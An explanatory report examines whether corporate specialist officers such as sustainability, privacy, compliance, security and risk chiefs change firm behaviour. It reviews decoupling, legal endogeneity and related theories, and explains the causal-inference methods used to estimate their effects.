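# Do Specialist Officers Change Firm Behavior? Evidence from Sustainability, Privacy, Compliance, Security and Risk Chiefs

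## What specialist officers are and what counts as changing a firm

A specialist officer is a senior manager whose job is to handle one area of outside concern, such as pollution, privacy or legal compliance. Large companies have created these posts since the 1980s, often after a scandal or under the threat of a new law. Many specialist officers have titles beginning with "chief", such as chief sustainability officer, chief privacy officer or chief risk officer. Researchers in management, sociology, economics and law have studied whether these officers change how firms behave.

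The appointment of a specialist officer is hard to interpret because it can be a sign of reform or a substitute for it. A firm might hire a sustainability chief because it needs someone to run its effort to cut pollution, or it might publicize the hire so that regulators and customers stop asking about its pollution, and then go on as before.

The chemical company DuPont shows how hard these are to tell apart. In 2004 it became the first public company in the United States to appoint a chief sustainability officer, Linda Fisher, a former deputy head of the federal Environmental Protection Agency. Corporate Knights, a Canadian business magazine, suggests that DuPont may have hired her to improve a troubled environmental image, and credits her with changes over the next 12 years that notably reduced pollution. Both could be true, but a chemical company facing legal and public pressure might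 have cut its pollution in those years under any manager, and one firm's history cannot rule that out.

### The main posts

Ethics and compliance officers write codes of conduct, train employees in them and set up procedures for reporting and punishing breaches. The Ethics and Compliance Initiative's *Timeline of Business Ethics and Compliance* places the first business ethics office at General Dynamics, a weapons maker, in 1985, amid scandals over military contracts. W. Michael Hoffman, the first director of the ethics officers' professional association, recalled in an interview with ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, that some chief executives acted to head off further regulation of their industry. The US Sentencing Guidelines for organizations, issued in 1991, then gave firms in every industry a reason to set up ethics offices too.

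Chief privacy officers decide how a company may collect, use and share personal data, and they review how new products and deals would handle it. Many in the field regard Jennifer Barrett, who took the role at the data broker Acxiom in 1991, as the first, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *A Chat with Jennifer Barrett* (2010). The title spread around 2000, when companies were moving business online. Communications of the ACM's *News Track* attributed the new posts largely to government scrutiny. The Federal Trade Commission had sued to stop a bankrupt toy retailer from selling its customer records, and a new law restricted the collection of data from children. A later European rule required many organizations to appoint a data protection officer.

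A chief risk officer measures the losses that a bank or other firm could suffer, from bad loans to failed trades, and proposes limits on them. James Lam, at the finance company GE Capital in 1993, is generally accepted as the first person to hold the title, according to *Organizational responses to risk* (Power, 2009). *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017) recounts that many banks created the post after regulators introduced policies at the turn of the century to control risk-taking. A rule under the Dodd-Frank Act later required the largest American banks to have a chief risk officer.

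Chief information security officers protect a firm's computer systems and data from intruders and direct the response to break-ins. After a serious hack at Citicorp, the board told the chief executive to recruit a security executive. In 1995 he hired Steve Katz, whom SecurityWeek calls the world's first chief information security officer. The hack had hit the bank's electronic funds transfer system, according to *From Humble Beginnings*, an account by ISACA, a professional body for information technology.

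Sustainability chiefs track a company's environmental and social effects, set targets for areas such as emissions and waste, and report on progress. Investors, customers and campaigners pressed companies to do this work, partly through reporting demands. Scott Wicker, sustainability chief at the parcel carrier UPS, said in Weinreb Group's *CSO Back Story* (2011) that an international reporting standard required such complex data that UPS had to change how it governed sustainability.

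Diversity officers oversee how firms recruit, pay and promote women and minorities, and run training and mentoring schemes. The role grew out of the equal-opportunity offices that American employers set up after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination at work. The "chief" title came decades later. Weinreb Group's *2025 Chief Sustainability Officer Report* (2025) links a surge in corporate diversity spending to the demands for racial justice that followed the murder of George Floyd in 2020, and notes a backlash since.

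### Advice, command and the power to stop

Management writers distinguish line managers from staff officers. Line managers run operations, such as a factory, a sales force or a product team, and answer for their output and profit. Staff officers advise line managers, supply them with expertise or check their work. A specialist officer is almost always staff. INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Make the Most of a Chief Sustainability Officer* describes a sustainability chief's main job as identifying areas of concern and suggesting how the company might do better. If the chief suggests that a plant burn less gas, the plant manager has to agree, or somebody more senior has to give the order.

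Weinreb Group, an American search firm that recruits sustainability executives, asked sustainability officers which attributes their success depended on. The most common answer, chosen by 55%, was the ability to influence without authority (*The 2026 Chief Sustainability Officer Report*, 2026). A few firms avoid this lack of authority by merging the roles. At the furniture retailer Ikea, Corporate Knights reports, the chief executive for each country is also its sustainability chief. That person can order changes directly, but no separate officer is left to check those decisions.

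A staff officer's influence depends partly on the reporting line, meaning the person or body the officer answers to, who can set the officer's budget, pay and tenure. An officer who reviews her own boss's decisions may have to contradict the person who can dismiss her. Clifford Rossi, a finance professor quoted by Smith Brain Trust (2017), a publication of the University of Maryland's business school, saw "a clear conflict" in the old practice of having bank risk chiefs report to the chief executive or the finance chief. He credited later guidance from bank supervisors with giving risk chiefs a direct line to the board of directors. SCCE, the American professional association for compliance specialists, takes a similar view, citing a 2007 white paper that called the reporting line "perhaps the single biggest influence" on an officer's credibility and authority.

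In CIO's *Oh No, Not Another O!*, a magazine article on the first wave of privacy chiefs, however, the publisher of a long-running privacy newsletter said that it hardly mattered whom they reported to. Only one of the privacy chiefs interviewed reported to the chief executive. The others reported to the general counsel (the company's top lawyer), the chief operating officer or a vice president, and some of them still stopped practices or deals. These are practitioners' impressions, and a handful of interviews cannot show how the same people would have fared under a different boss.

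An officer with "chief" in the title does not necessarily belong to the top management team, the small group of executives who run the firm with the chief executive. Members hear about a planned factory or acquisition while the team is still debating it, whereas an officer outside the team may not hear about it until the decision is made. Of the 29 sustainability chiefs whom Weinreb Group found in 2011, only 12 sat on an executive committee responsible for the company's overall strategy. They had 4.2 direct reports on average. *What do we need to know about the Chief Information Security Officer?* (2025), a literature review, lists security chiefs' legitimacy among senior executives as a problem that still needs research.

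Stop authority, the strongest form, is the power to delay or block a product, transaction or project without first getting a superior's consent. Outsiders have trouble identifying it because they may see only that a project ended, not whether the officer blocked it or persuaded colleagues to drop it. In CIO, privacy chief Michael Lamb of AT&T learned that some of the company's wireless services used customers' telephone numbers as their identification numbers, which could expose the numbers to strangers. The article describes him as vetoing the practice, but by Lamb's own account he found out what was going on, confirmed that a change was possible and worked with executives to prevent a repeat. Ray Everett-Church, privacy chief at an internet advertising firm, recalled a deal to tailor websites to people's online profiles. The deal was dropped after staff traced where the data would flow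 and decided that they could not keep it private. Both men plainly had influence, but proving stop authority would require a case in which the line manager wanted to go ahead, the officer refused, and the project stopped without a ruling from above.

### Four levels of change

"Has anything changed?" was the question that one analyst put to CIO about companies with a new privacy chief. The answer depends on where one looks, and there are at least four places:

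- **Formal structure:** the posts, committees and written policies that a firm has.
- **Internal process:** what employees do to carry out a policy, such as training, audits, reviews and reports.
- **Conduct:** what the firm does to people and things outside it, including what it sells, discharges or discloses.
- **Outcome in the world:** the condition of those people and things afterwards.

An imaginary chemical company has a plant that releases 40 tonnes of solvent a year into a river. The company appoints a sustainability chief and adopts a policy of reducing discharges, which changes its formal structure. The new officer designs a monthly reporting form, trains the plant's engineers and sends auditors, who find that the forms are complete. The company's internal process has now changed too. But the plant manager's bonus still depends on tonnes of product shipped, installing a treatment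 unit would close the line for six weeks, and the officer cannot order the closure. A year later the plant has twelve accurate reports on file and has released another 40 tonnes of solvent, so neither the firm's conduct nor the river's condition has changed.

A company's conduct can also improve without improving outcomes. If the company did install the treatment unit, but a new factory upstream began releasing the same solvent, the river might not get cleaner. A study of outcomes can therefore miss a real change in conduct, while a study of structure can find an effect even when nothing changed outside the head office.

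Evidence on real cases often covers only one or two levels. At the telephone company Verizon, a hurriedly built web page let a customer see other customers' information. According to an article in CIO, Shelley Harms, the privacy chief, and the company's technology chief then introduced a policy requiring staff to test later projects against hacking. This was a sensible change in process, but the article doesn't include a count of the flawed pages Verizon released before and after it, so we can't tell whether conduct changed.

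In 1986 American defense contractors launched the Defense Industry Initiative, a joint promise to police their own ethics. Two years later Pentagon officials disclosed that 37 of the 46 signatories were under investigation, in at least 250 cases of contracting misconduct, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. Critics took this as proof that self-policing had failed, although an investigation is not a conviction and some of the conduct may have predated the promise. Still, signing the initiative was a poor guide to whether the government was investigating a contractor.

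Evidence also gets harder to collect further down the list. Anyone can look up a job title. Information on internal process usually comes from surveys, which the officers themselves often fill in. Inspection records and regulators' files document conduct, but only where somebody inspects. Changes in a river's condition or in the number of people harmed by fraud have many causes besides how one company is organized.

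### How common the posts are

Counts of officers measure formal structure and vary with the definition used. Most of the available figures are old. *Ethics Officers Gaining Acceptance*, a survey published in 1993, found an ethics officer at 65 of 205 firms, but only 21% of the firms approached had replied, and those with an ethics program may have been more likely to reply. In 2008 Hoffman told ACC Docket that virtually every major corporation had an ethics officer. At the time of the CIO article, estimates of the number of American privacy chiefs went no higher than 100. Risk chiefs were rare in banking in the late 1990s but had become senior executives by 2007, when American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* remarked that they had risen just as the industry's risk management seemed to be failing.

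Among specialist officers, sustainability chiefs have the best counts over time. These come from Weinreb Group, a recruiter that places sustainability chiefs and so has an interest in the profession doing well. It counts only people whose title includes the exact words "chief sustainability officer". It found 29 at US-listed companies in 2011, with Fisher in 2004 as the first. INSEAD Knowledge, which includes other titles, counted 25 in the S&P 500 index of large American companies in 2004 and 90 in 2014. Both sources show growth, which later sped up. Eight public companies named their first sustainability chief in 2018 and more than 40 did in 2022, according to Weinreb Group figures that Gelfand (2023) reported for Stanford's business school.

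In July 2026 Weinreb Group counted 193, down from 216 eighteen months earlier and the first decline since its counts began. Departures had continued at their usual rate, but companies had made far fewer new appointments. The two counts differ slightly in coverage, because the 2026 list requires a listing on one of the two main American stock exchanges and the previous list had a looser rule. Still, Weinreb Group is a recruiter and has little reason to exaggerate a shrinking market, which makes it easier to believe that the number fell.

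The same survey found a sharper fall in the share of sustainability chiefs who report to the chief executive, from 33% in January 2025 to 14%. Only 69 people responded, 36% of those on the list, so 14% is about ten officers. More sustainability chiefs now report to the legal department, continuing a shift that Weinreb Group measured between 2023 and 2025, when the proportion doubled to about a fifth. The firm says this is because the work has matured, and chief executives who set up the function then move it to wherever it is most useful, but the numbers would look the same if the officers had lost standing.

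Weinreb Group supports the more hopeful reading by pointing out that 80% of respondents had level or higher budgets, and that 42% had seen the number of sustainability staff grow elsewhere in the company. But the survey reached only people who still held the title, so it left out companies that had dropped the post since the previous count.

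## Why a firm might create a post that changes nothing

A post can spread from firm to firm without anyone showing that it works. Since the 1970s, sociologists have explained this by arguing that a firm benefits from merely having the post, chiefly by winning the approval of regulators, courts, investors and customers. Other researchers expect a new executive to redirect the firm, or expect a post created for appearances to eventually change what the firm does. A few mechanisms could even make the firm behave worse.

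### Structures that outsiders approve of

The oldest of these accounts is *Institutionalized Organizations*, by the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977). Researchers who studied organizations closely kept finding that employees broke the rules and that managers made decisions nobody carried out. These findings conflicted with the usual theory at the time, that organizations have departments, job titles and written rules to coordinate work. If formal structure coordinates work so badly, something else must explain why organizations have so much of it.

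The sociologists Meyer and Rowan looked for the explanation outside the organization. Laws, professions, universities and public opinion all convey ideas about what a properly run organization has. Meyer and Rowan called these ideas myths because people take them for granted without checking their results, though a myth in this sense may be true. Once pollution becomes a public issue, for example, a profession of environmental specialists develops, with its own training and standard programs, and a company can copy all three.

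A company that copies the expected department gains legitimacy, meaning other people accept that the company is run as it should be. Legitimacy brings in money and support and protects the company from awkward questions, while a company without the department looks negligent. The article gives the example of "No Smoking" signs, which a building's owner needs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anybody enforces them. Safety departments serve the same purpose. So do economic forecasts that nobody in the company reads or believes, because managers can cite them as proof of prudence if their plans fail.

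The approved structure then interferes with the work. It costs money, its general rules fit particular cases poorly, and different audiences want incompatible things. The organization could refuse the structure, but it would lose the approval. It could follow the rules rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, but they would soon become disillusioned. Admitting that the structure does not fit the work, or promising to reform it later, would discredit the current structure.

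The more stable solution is decoupling, a gap between formal structure and daily practice. Managers hand the matter to professionals and seldom inspect their work. They keep the goals vague and measure activity instead of results, as when a hospital counts the patients it treated rather than those it cured. Boards, accrediting bodies and government agencies help maintain the gap because they tend to accept credentials at face value, since inspection would disturb a relationship that suits both sides.

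A firm can create such a post, on this account, without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan thought people's confidence in such structures was "in no way fraudulent" and could lead staff to work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. They took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse overall.

They did expect decoupling to vary with how easily outsiders can judge what an organization produces. Customers can inspect a car, so a carmaker can rely less on ceremony than a school, whose product is hard to appraise. By the same reasoning, a sustainability chief at a plant whose discharge is monitored should be harder to ignore than a privacy chief whose failures customers may never discover.

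The article is a theoretical argument based largely on schools and hospitals, with no measurements of companies before and after they created a post. It is also hard to refute, because a gap between policy and practice confirms it, while the absence of a gap can be explained by saying that the firm's work is easy to inspect. To test the argument, a researcher has to say beforehand which firms should show a gap. Researchers tried to do this in later surveys by distinguishing ethics programs that managers built into daily work from those they kept separate from it.

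DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that organizations in an established field become alike because each is rationally trying to cope with uncertainty. A bank that does not know how to satisfy its regulator might reasonably copy a rival that seems to have managed it by appointing a risk chief. If many banks did this, the post would spread in the same way whether or not the first bank's risk chief had done any good.

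Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Among companies under identical pressure, some managers decoupled policy from practice on purpose, while in other companies the gap emerged from local decisions that nobody had coordinated. An outsider would see the same unused policy in both cases, but better coordination might close an accidental gap and would do little about a deliberate one.

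### When courts accept the office as compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, added the courts to this account in her work on American employment discrimination. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains, in a summary of her 1992 article *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 did not clearly define discrimination. Employers therefore had to work out what compliance meant, and many created equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and formal rules for discipline. Edelman had already traced the spread of such protections to the legal climate around employers in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990).

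The structures then acquired legal value. Personnel managers and company lawyers recommended them as protection against lawsuits, and as more employers adopted them, they came to look like what a law-abiding employer does. Employers' lawyers made that argument in court, and judges began to accept it. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because organizations partly shape the law meant to regulate them. Dobbin's *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a review of Edelman's book on the subject, describes "an army of experts", including consultants, insurers and judges, who developed and justified symbolic measures.

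If a judge will credit an equal-opportunity office that does nothing, an employer gains from having one and has less reason to give it real authority. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) summarizes earlier research as showing that employers set up such offices without giving them real authority to change discriminatory behavior.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) provide quantitative evidence for this part of the theory in *When organizations rule*. In a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999, they looked for deference, meaning that a judge inferred from the mere presence of a policy or office that the employer had not discriminated. Deference became more common over the period. Judges deferred most when the plaintiffs had little clout and when the case depended on something nobody could observe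 directly, such as the employer's intent.

Krieger and colleagues then examined 989 opinions to see who won. A deferential judge notes that a company has a policy and looks no further, but in a 1986 case the judge checked how the policy had been applied. A woman at a Mississippi power company had lost a promotion, and the company cited its policy against nepotism, since her husband also worked there. The judge ruled for her after finding that the company had often not applied the policy to men whose wives worked there, and had never mentioned it to her until she complained.

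Employees fared much worse when judges deferred to employers' structures. In the study's statistical model, each structure that a judge accepted without examining it had a coefficient of −1.10, which multiplies the plaintiff's odds of at least a partial win by about 0.33. That would reduce a 43% chance of such a win, the sample average, to about 20%. A structure that the judge had examined and found adequate helped the employer only slightly more (−1.19). By 1999, trial courts deferred in over 35% of opinions, up from 20% to 30% in the 1970s and 1980s.

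Perhaps judges decide for the employer first and mention the policy afterwards. To check, the researchers looked separately at 450 opinions on employers' requests to end a case before trial, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee and so should not defer. The coefficient hardly changed (−1.18), and it held up when they compared opinions by the same judge. Neither check measures how strong each employee's case was, so some of the gap could reflect employers who had good policies and had treated people fairly. The opinions also cover only one area of law and stop in 1999, so they don't show whether a privacy regulator or a bank supervisor is as easily satisfied.

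### Policies that staff follow to no effect

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reviewed the research and argued that the usual meaning of decoupling, a gap between policy and practice, was too narrow. They added means-ends decoupling, in which staff carry out a policy as written but it does not achieve its goal.

The imaginary chemical company described earlier is an example of this, because its engineers completed every report but its solvent discharges did not fall. If the plant manager had thrown the forms away, the gap would have been between policy and practice, and an auditor could have found it quickly. Because the forms are complete, the auditor reports no problems.

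Bromley and Powell linked the shift to growing demands for accountability and transparency, in areas from the environment to employee morale. When outsiders check whether a firm follows its policies, ignoring them becomes risky, so the firm puts real staff and money into carrying them out, even if nobody knows whether they work. On this account, a specialist officer may be busy, sincere and well funded and still have no effect on the problem the policies are meant to solve.

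A policy can also miss its goal because the problem is hard or the first attempt was wrong. A firm that cares about the result will then look for evidence that the policy has failed and replace it, while a firm that is content with the activity will keep measuring the activity.

### How a new executive could redirect the firm

These sociological theories leave little room for the officer as a person. Upper echelons theory, which Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason set out in 1984, focuses on the people at the top. Executives face more information than they can take in, so they notice only some of it and interpret that in light of their past experience and values. A firm's choices therefore partly reflect who its top managers are. If one of them is a former environmental regulator, for example, somebody may ask where the waste water will go when the team discusses a new factory.

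The theory implies that the officer's background matters, as does a seat on the top management team, although even a member of the team is only one of several people making decisions. The effect should also be larger where executives have more room to choose, a condition Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein later called managerial discretion. Executives have little discretion over a plant that has only one affordable way of making its product.

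Upper echelons theory is also a reason to distrust simple comparisons between firms with and without a specialist officer. If top managers' values shape what a firm does, a chief executive who already worries about pollution is more likely to appoint a sustainability chief, and would also be more likely to cut pollution without one.

William Ocasio's attention-based view of the firm, published in 1997, puts more weight on routines. What managers do depends on which issues they attend to, which in turn depends on their situation, including the meetings they attend and the reports they receive. A specialist officer can change those meetings and reports. If the operations meeting opens with the solvent figures, the plant manager has to explain them every month, even to colleagues who don't care about river pollution. An officer with an impressive title but no place on the agenda would have little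 effect.

But the managers in the example might study the figures every month and still decide that fixing the problem isn't worth six weeks of lost production. Their attention is also limited, so time spent on solvents may leave less time for worker safety.

### How a symbolic post can become real

Decoupling need not last. In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), the sociologist Tim Hallett described an urban elementary school where accountability had long been a formality and teachers ran their classrooms as they liked. A new principal took accountability seriously and began to monitor the teachers. Hallett called this recoupling, or tying an official ideal to daily practice. In the turmoil that followed, teachers no longer knew what to expect of their work, and many turned against the principal.

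A later manager can therefore enforce an unused policy, and open conflict may be a better sign of change than smooth cooperation. But Hallett's case is a single school, and a principal has authority over teachers. A specialist officer usually has to persuade line managers, so an officer who tried to enforce such a policy in a company could end up giving way.

Public promises can influence a firm more slowly. Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary set of social and environmental standards for banks that finance large projects such as dams and pipelines. Their 2012 article describes "creeping commitment". A bank might sign up for its reputation, but campaigners could then hold it to its promise, and its employees came to see the standard as something the bank should live up to. The research relies on accounts from people in and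 around the banks, so it is better evidence of how they talked about the standard than of which projects the banks declined to finance.

In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), an essay on corporate social responsibility, Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued that a gap between a company's words and its deeds can be useful, because employees and critics can demand that the company live up to the ideal it announced. On this view, appointing a sustainability chief before the company has a plan is a kind of public promise. A firm that dropped every aim it had not yet met would escape the charge of hypocrisy but might improve less.

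This is a more hopeful reading of the facts decoupling theorists cite, but it has a similar weakness, since any failure to change can be excused as a promise not yet kept. The argument can be tested only if it sets a time limit and specifies who will hold the firm to its word. If no campaigners, journalists or restless employees are watching, a firm could go on stating its aspirations indefinitely without acting on them.

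### How an officer could make matters worse

An officer may change the goal of the post before changing how the firm behaves. Dobbin and Sutton (1998) used records from 279 American organizations to trace the growth of personnel, antidiscrimination, safety and benefits departments. New federal employment law had spurred employers to create these departments, but over time middle managers stopped connecting them with the law and justified them in purely economic terms, as part of human resources management.

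The change of language can alter what the office works on. Krieger and colleagues, citing earlier research, describe how managers recast antidiscrimination policy as "diversity management", which could cover differences in dress style as well as race. Racism and sexism came to be treated as failures of communication between individuals. An officer has professional reasons to go along with this. Colleagues more readily welcome a program presented as a way to raise productivity than one presented as an accusation that they broke the law, and their support lets the officer keep a budget.

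This tradeoff might be worthwhile, because an office that can show a profit may survive after political pressure fades. Dobbin and Sutton tracked departments and how managers justified them, so their evidence does not show that employees were worse off. The harm arises if the new goal replaces the original one while the office's existence reassures outsiders that someone is still pursuing the original goal.

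The post can also do harm through its effect on the officer's colleagues. Moral licensing is the tendency to take more liberties after doing something that seems responsible. In a 2001 experiment by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller, participants who had a chance to reject openly sexist statements were afterwards more willing to say that a stereotypically male job suited a man better. Rejecting the statements had apparently assured them that they were not sexist.

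A trader might feel that the bank has become responsible by hiring a risk chief, and so feel freer to take risks. This goes further than what the experiment tested, because the good deed is the employer's, not the trader's. The laboratory evidence is also modest. A 2015 review by Irene Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 studies and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. Effects were larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests the true effect is smaller than this average. Researchers have since looked for licensing in banks that had to appoint a risk chief. They had to distinguish it from delegation, in which managers stop watching for a danger because they think it is now somebody else's job.

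### What each theory predicts

Some of these accounts are indistinguishable soon after an appointment. If nothing has changed after a year, the post may be decoupled, or it may have no effect until someone enforces it. A rise in recorded breaches could mean that colleagues have become careless or that the officer has started recording breaches properly. The predictions below therefore cover several years of conduct. More than one can hold at once, since an officer could improve the firm's conduct in one area while colleagues become less careful in another.

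| Theory | Prediction after an appointment | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling of policy from practice: Meyer and Rowan | Policies and displays of confidence multiply. Conduct hardly changes, above all where outsiders cannot measure it. | Conduct improves even where no outsider could have checked. |
| Legal endogeneity: Edelman and colleagues | Officers have little authority, yet courts treat the post as evidence of compliance. | Judges ask what the officer has done before giving the firm any credit. |
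| Means-ends decoupling: Bromley and Powell | Staff follow the new policies, but the problem remains. | The problem shrinks most where staff follow the policies most fully. |
| Upper echelons theory | Decisions shift toward the officer's concerns, more so if the officer sits on the top management team. | Similar firms change equally, whatever the officer's seat or background. |
| Attention-based view | The issue takes up more of leaders' time, and their decisions change. | Leaders discuss the issue more and decide as before. |
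| Recoupling | Little happens until somebody enforces the policy, and then conflict breaks out. | Managers try to enforce the policy and daily work stays the same. |
| Aspirational talk | Critics and employees quote the firm's promises, and conduct moves toward them. | Years of such pressure change only the wording of the promises. |
| Goal reshaping: Dobbin and Sutton | The office survives, but its aims drift toward profit or the officer's profession. | The office keeps working on the original harm after outside pressure fades. |
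| Moral licensing | Colleagues take more liberties because the firm now seems responsible. | Colleagues behave no worse, including in areas the officer does not check. |

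## How to tell whether an appointment caused a change

The effect of a specialist officer is the difference between what a firm did with the officer and what it would have done over the same period without one. Suppose a company released 40 tonnes of solvent in the year after it hired a sustainability chief, and would have released 50 tonnes without her. In that case, she reduced the company's releases by 10 tonnes. Researchers can look up the 40 tonnes, but they have to estimate the unobservable 50, usually from the company's own past or from other companies.

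A randomized experiment would give the best estimate of an officer's effect. Researchers would choose half of a large group of firms at random, give each of them an officer, and follow both halves for several years. Because only chance decided which firms got an officer, the two halves would otherwise be alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Firms don't appoint executives at random, so researchers have to study appointments that firms made for their own reasons or because a law required them.

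### Why simple comparisons mislead

Firms that appoint an officer already differ from firms that do not, and this selection problem can bias a comparison between them in either direction. Sustainability chiefs will look effective if the chief executives who appoint them already worry about pollution, but harmful if firms hire them because of heavy pollution.

Sometimes a harm leads a firm to appoint an officer, which is reverse causation. Citicorp hired its first security chief after a serious hack, so a researcher who found more hacks at banks with security chiefs could wrongly conclude that the chiefs caused them. Counting only the hacks that came after each appointment helps, but a bank with old, vulnerable systems may keep getting hacked more often than others for years.

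Companies also tend to change several things at once. After a spill, a board might replace the plant manager, order a treatment unit and appoint a sustainability chief in the same month. If emissions then fall, researchers cannot tell from the appointment date alone how much of the drop is due to the chief and how much to the treatment unit. The unit counts as part of the chief's effect only if she persuaded the board to buy it and the board would not have done so otherwise.

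Accidents, fraud losses and emissions vary from year to year, partly by chance. A firm that hires an officer after an unusually bad year will probably have a better year next, whoever it hires. This effect, called regression to the mean, makes officers look effective if firms tend to appoint them after unusually bad years.

Better recording of breaches can make a firm's conduct look worse. If a compliance chief opens a complaints hotline, recorded breaches may rise while actual breaches fall. Researchers can reduce this problem by using measurements the officer does not control, such as river water samples taken by a regulator.

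### One set of figures, four answers

An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Some firms have a spill and then appoint sustainability chiefs, while others have no spill and appoint nobody. The figures are the average units of a pollutant emitted per firm.

| | Two years before the hire | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that appoint | 100 | 120 | 105 |
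| Other firms | 80 | 80 | 76 |

There are at least four ways to calculate the officers' effect from this table. Each compares the 105 units that the appointing firms emitted with a different estimate of what they would have emitted without an officer.

| Comparison | Assumed emissions without officers | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing firms against other firms, year after | 76 | +29 |
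| Appointing firms, year after against year before | 120 | −15 |
| Difference-in-differences from the year before | 116 | −11 |
| Difference-in-differences from two years before | 96 | +9 |

The +29 is mostly selection, since the appointing firms emitted 20 units more than the others even before the spill. The −15 is the effect of the appointment only if emissions would otherwise have stayed at 120, but they fell by 4 units even at firms that appointed nobody, perhaps because fuel got cleaner. Difference-in-differences allows for this by subtracting the other firms' change. The resulting estimate is −11 (−15 minus −4) when measured from the year before, but +9 (+5 minus −4) when measured from two years before.

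The last two answers differ because of the spill. If the spill was a single accident, emissions would have fallen back to about 96 without an officer (100 less the 4 units that everyone saved), and +9 is the better estimate. If the spill wrecked a filter that takes years to replace, emissions would have stayed high, and −11 is the better estimate.

A longer history would favor +9 if it showed that the firms emitted about 100 units in most years, with occasional jumps that disappeared within a year. A comparison with firms that had a similar spill but appointed nobody would be better evidence. If emissions at those firms fell from 120 to 97, the firms with officers did 8 units worse than expected. If emissions there fell only to 115, the firms with officers did 10 units better.

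Even the +9 would not prove that officers increased pollution. Suppose the officers installed better meters, which detected 12 units that the old ones had always missed. With the old meters, the firms would have recorded 93 units, and the apparent effect would be −3.

### What the main methods fix

To account for differences they can measure, researchers match each appointing firm with a similar firm that has no officer, for example one of the same size, in the same industry and with the same past emissions. Unrecorded differences remain, such as how much the chief executive cares about pollution. Matching on a single bad year can make the comparison worse. For example, it would pair a firm that emitted 120 units because of a spill with a firm that emits 120 every year.

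Fixed effects control for anything about a firm that stays the same, measured or not. Researchers give each firm its own baseline in the statistical model, which compares the firm with itself in other years. They usually give each year a baseline too, which removes changes common to all firms, such as a recession. Fixed effects don't remove anything else that changed at the firm around the time of the appointment, such as a spill or a package of reforms. With all three years of the example, a fixed-effects model would take the average of 100 and 120 as the starting point and give an effect of −1. That figure is the midpoint between −11 and +9, but a reader who saw only the −1 might conclude that officers do nothing.

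Difference-in-differences relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the officers, emissions at the appointing firms would have changed by the same amount as at the other firms. The levels of emissions can differ. Researchers check whether emissions in the two groups changed by similar amounts before the appointments. The firms in the example fail this check, because one group's emissions rose by 20 units while the other's stayed flat. Passing the check supports the assumption but does little to rule out the effects of other reforms that began in the same month the officer started, since those reforms would not have affected emissions in earlier years.

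Comparisons can also mislead when appointments happen in different years, as they did in studies of university diversity officers. For example, some firms might appoint officers in 2010 and others in 2014, with every officer cutting emissions by 5 units in the first year and by another 5 in each later year. A standard fixed-effects model partly uses the 2010 firms as a comparison for the 2014 firms. Emissions fall by 5 units in both groups in 2014, so this comparison shows no effect even though every officer cuts emissions. Newer methods, including one that Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published in 2021, compare firms that have appointed an officer only with firms that have not yet done so or never do. This removes the faulty comparison but does not explain why some firms appointed earlier than others.

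An instrument is something that makes a firm more likely to appoint an officer and affects the outcome only through that appointment. Researchers then use only the differences in appointments that the instrument predicts. One candidate is how many peer firms have appointed such an officer. If most chemical companies have a sustainability chief, another may appoint one to keep up. A valid instrument deals with both selection and reverse causation. But a new pollution law could lead a company's rivals to appoint sustainability chiefs and also force the company itself to cut emissions. The rivals' appointments would then predict lower emissions even if the officers had no effect, and no statistical test can fully rule this out.

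Regression discontinuity compares firms just above and just below the threshold at which a rule starts to apply. If a law required a privacy officer at every firm with at least 500 employees, a firm with 505 would probably resemble a firm with 495 in most other ways. A sudden difference in conduct at 500 would be good evidence that the law caused it. The comparison fails if firms stay at 499 employees to avoid the law, or if other rules start at the same size. It also provides little evidence about firms with 50,000 employees. Researchers have used the Dodd-Frank requirement for bank risk chiefs as a natural experiment.

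### How new methods changed the answer on marketing chiefs

A chief marketing officer's job is to win customers, so this report does not count marketing chiefs as specialist officers. But studies of them have the same selection problem, and one dispute shows the effect of applying different methods to nearly the same firms.

In 2008 Pravin Nath and Vijay Mahajan published a study of 167 large public companies from 2000 to 2004. They counted a company as having a marketing chief if someone on its top management team had "marketing" in their title. Having one made no detectable difference to sales growth or to Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. Germann, Ebbes and Grewal report in *The Chief Marketing Officer Matters!* (2015) that one commentator advised marketing chiefs to "hide this publication".

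Nath and Mahajan averaged each company's figures over the five years and compared the averages, a method called between-effects regression. This method does not capture changes within a company over time, such as a rise in its value after it hires a marketing chief. They also assumed that having a marketing chief was unrelated to unmeasured causes of success, because a statistical test showed no evidence against this assumption.

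Germann and colleagues first repeated this analysis on 123 companies and also found no effect. When they tried other methods on the same companies and years, the models that used instruments showed a positive effect. When they added more industries or extended the data to 2011, the effect was positive and statistically significant under every method except between-effects regression. They estimated that Tobin's q was about 15% higher at companies with a marketing chief.

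The choice of method mattered, since between-effects regression showed no effect even in the largest sample. It averages that sample's 1,604 yearly observations into one per company, leaving 155, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The original result was therefore weak evidence that marketing chiefs make no difference. The additional data also mattered, because only some of the newer methods showed an effect in the original companies and years.

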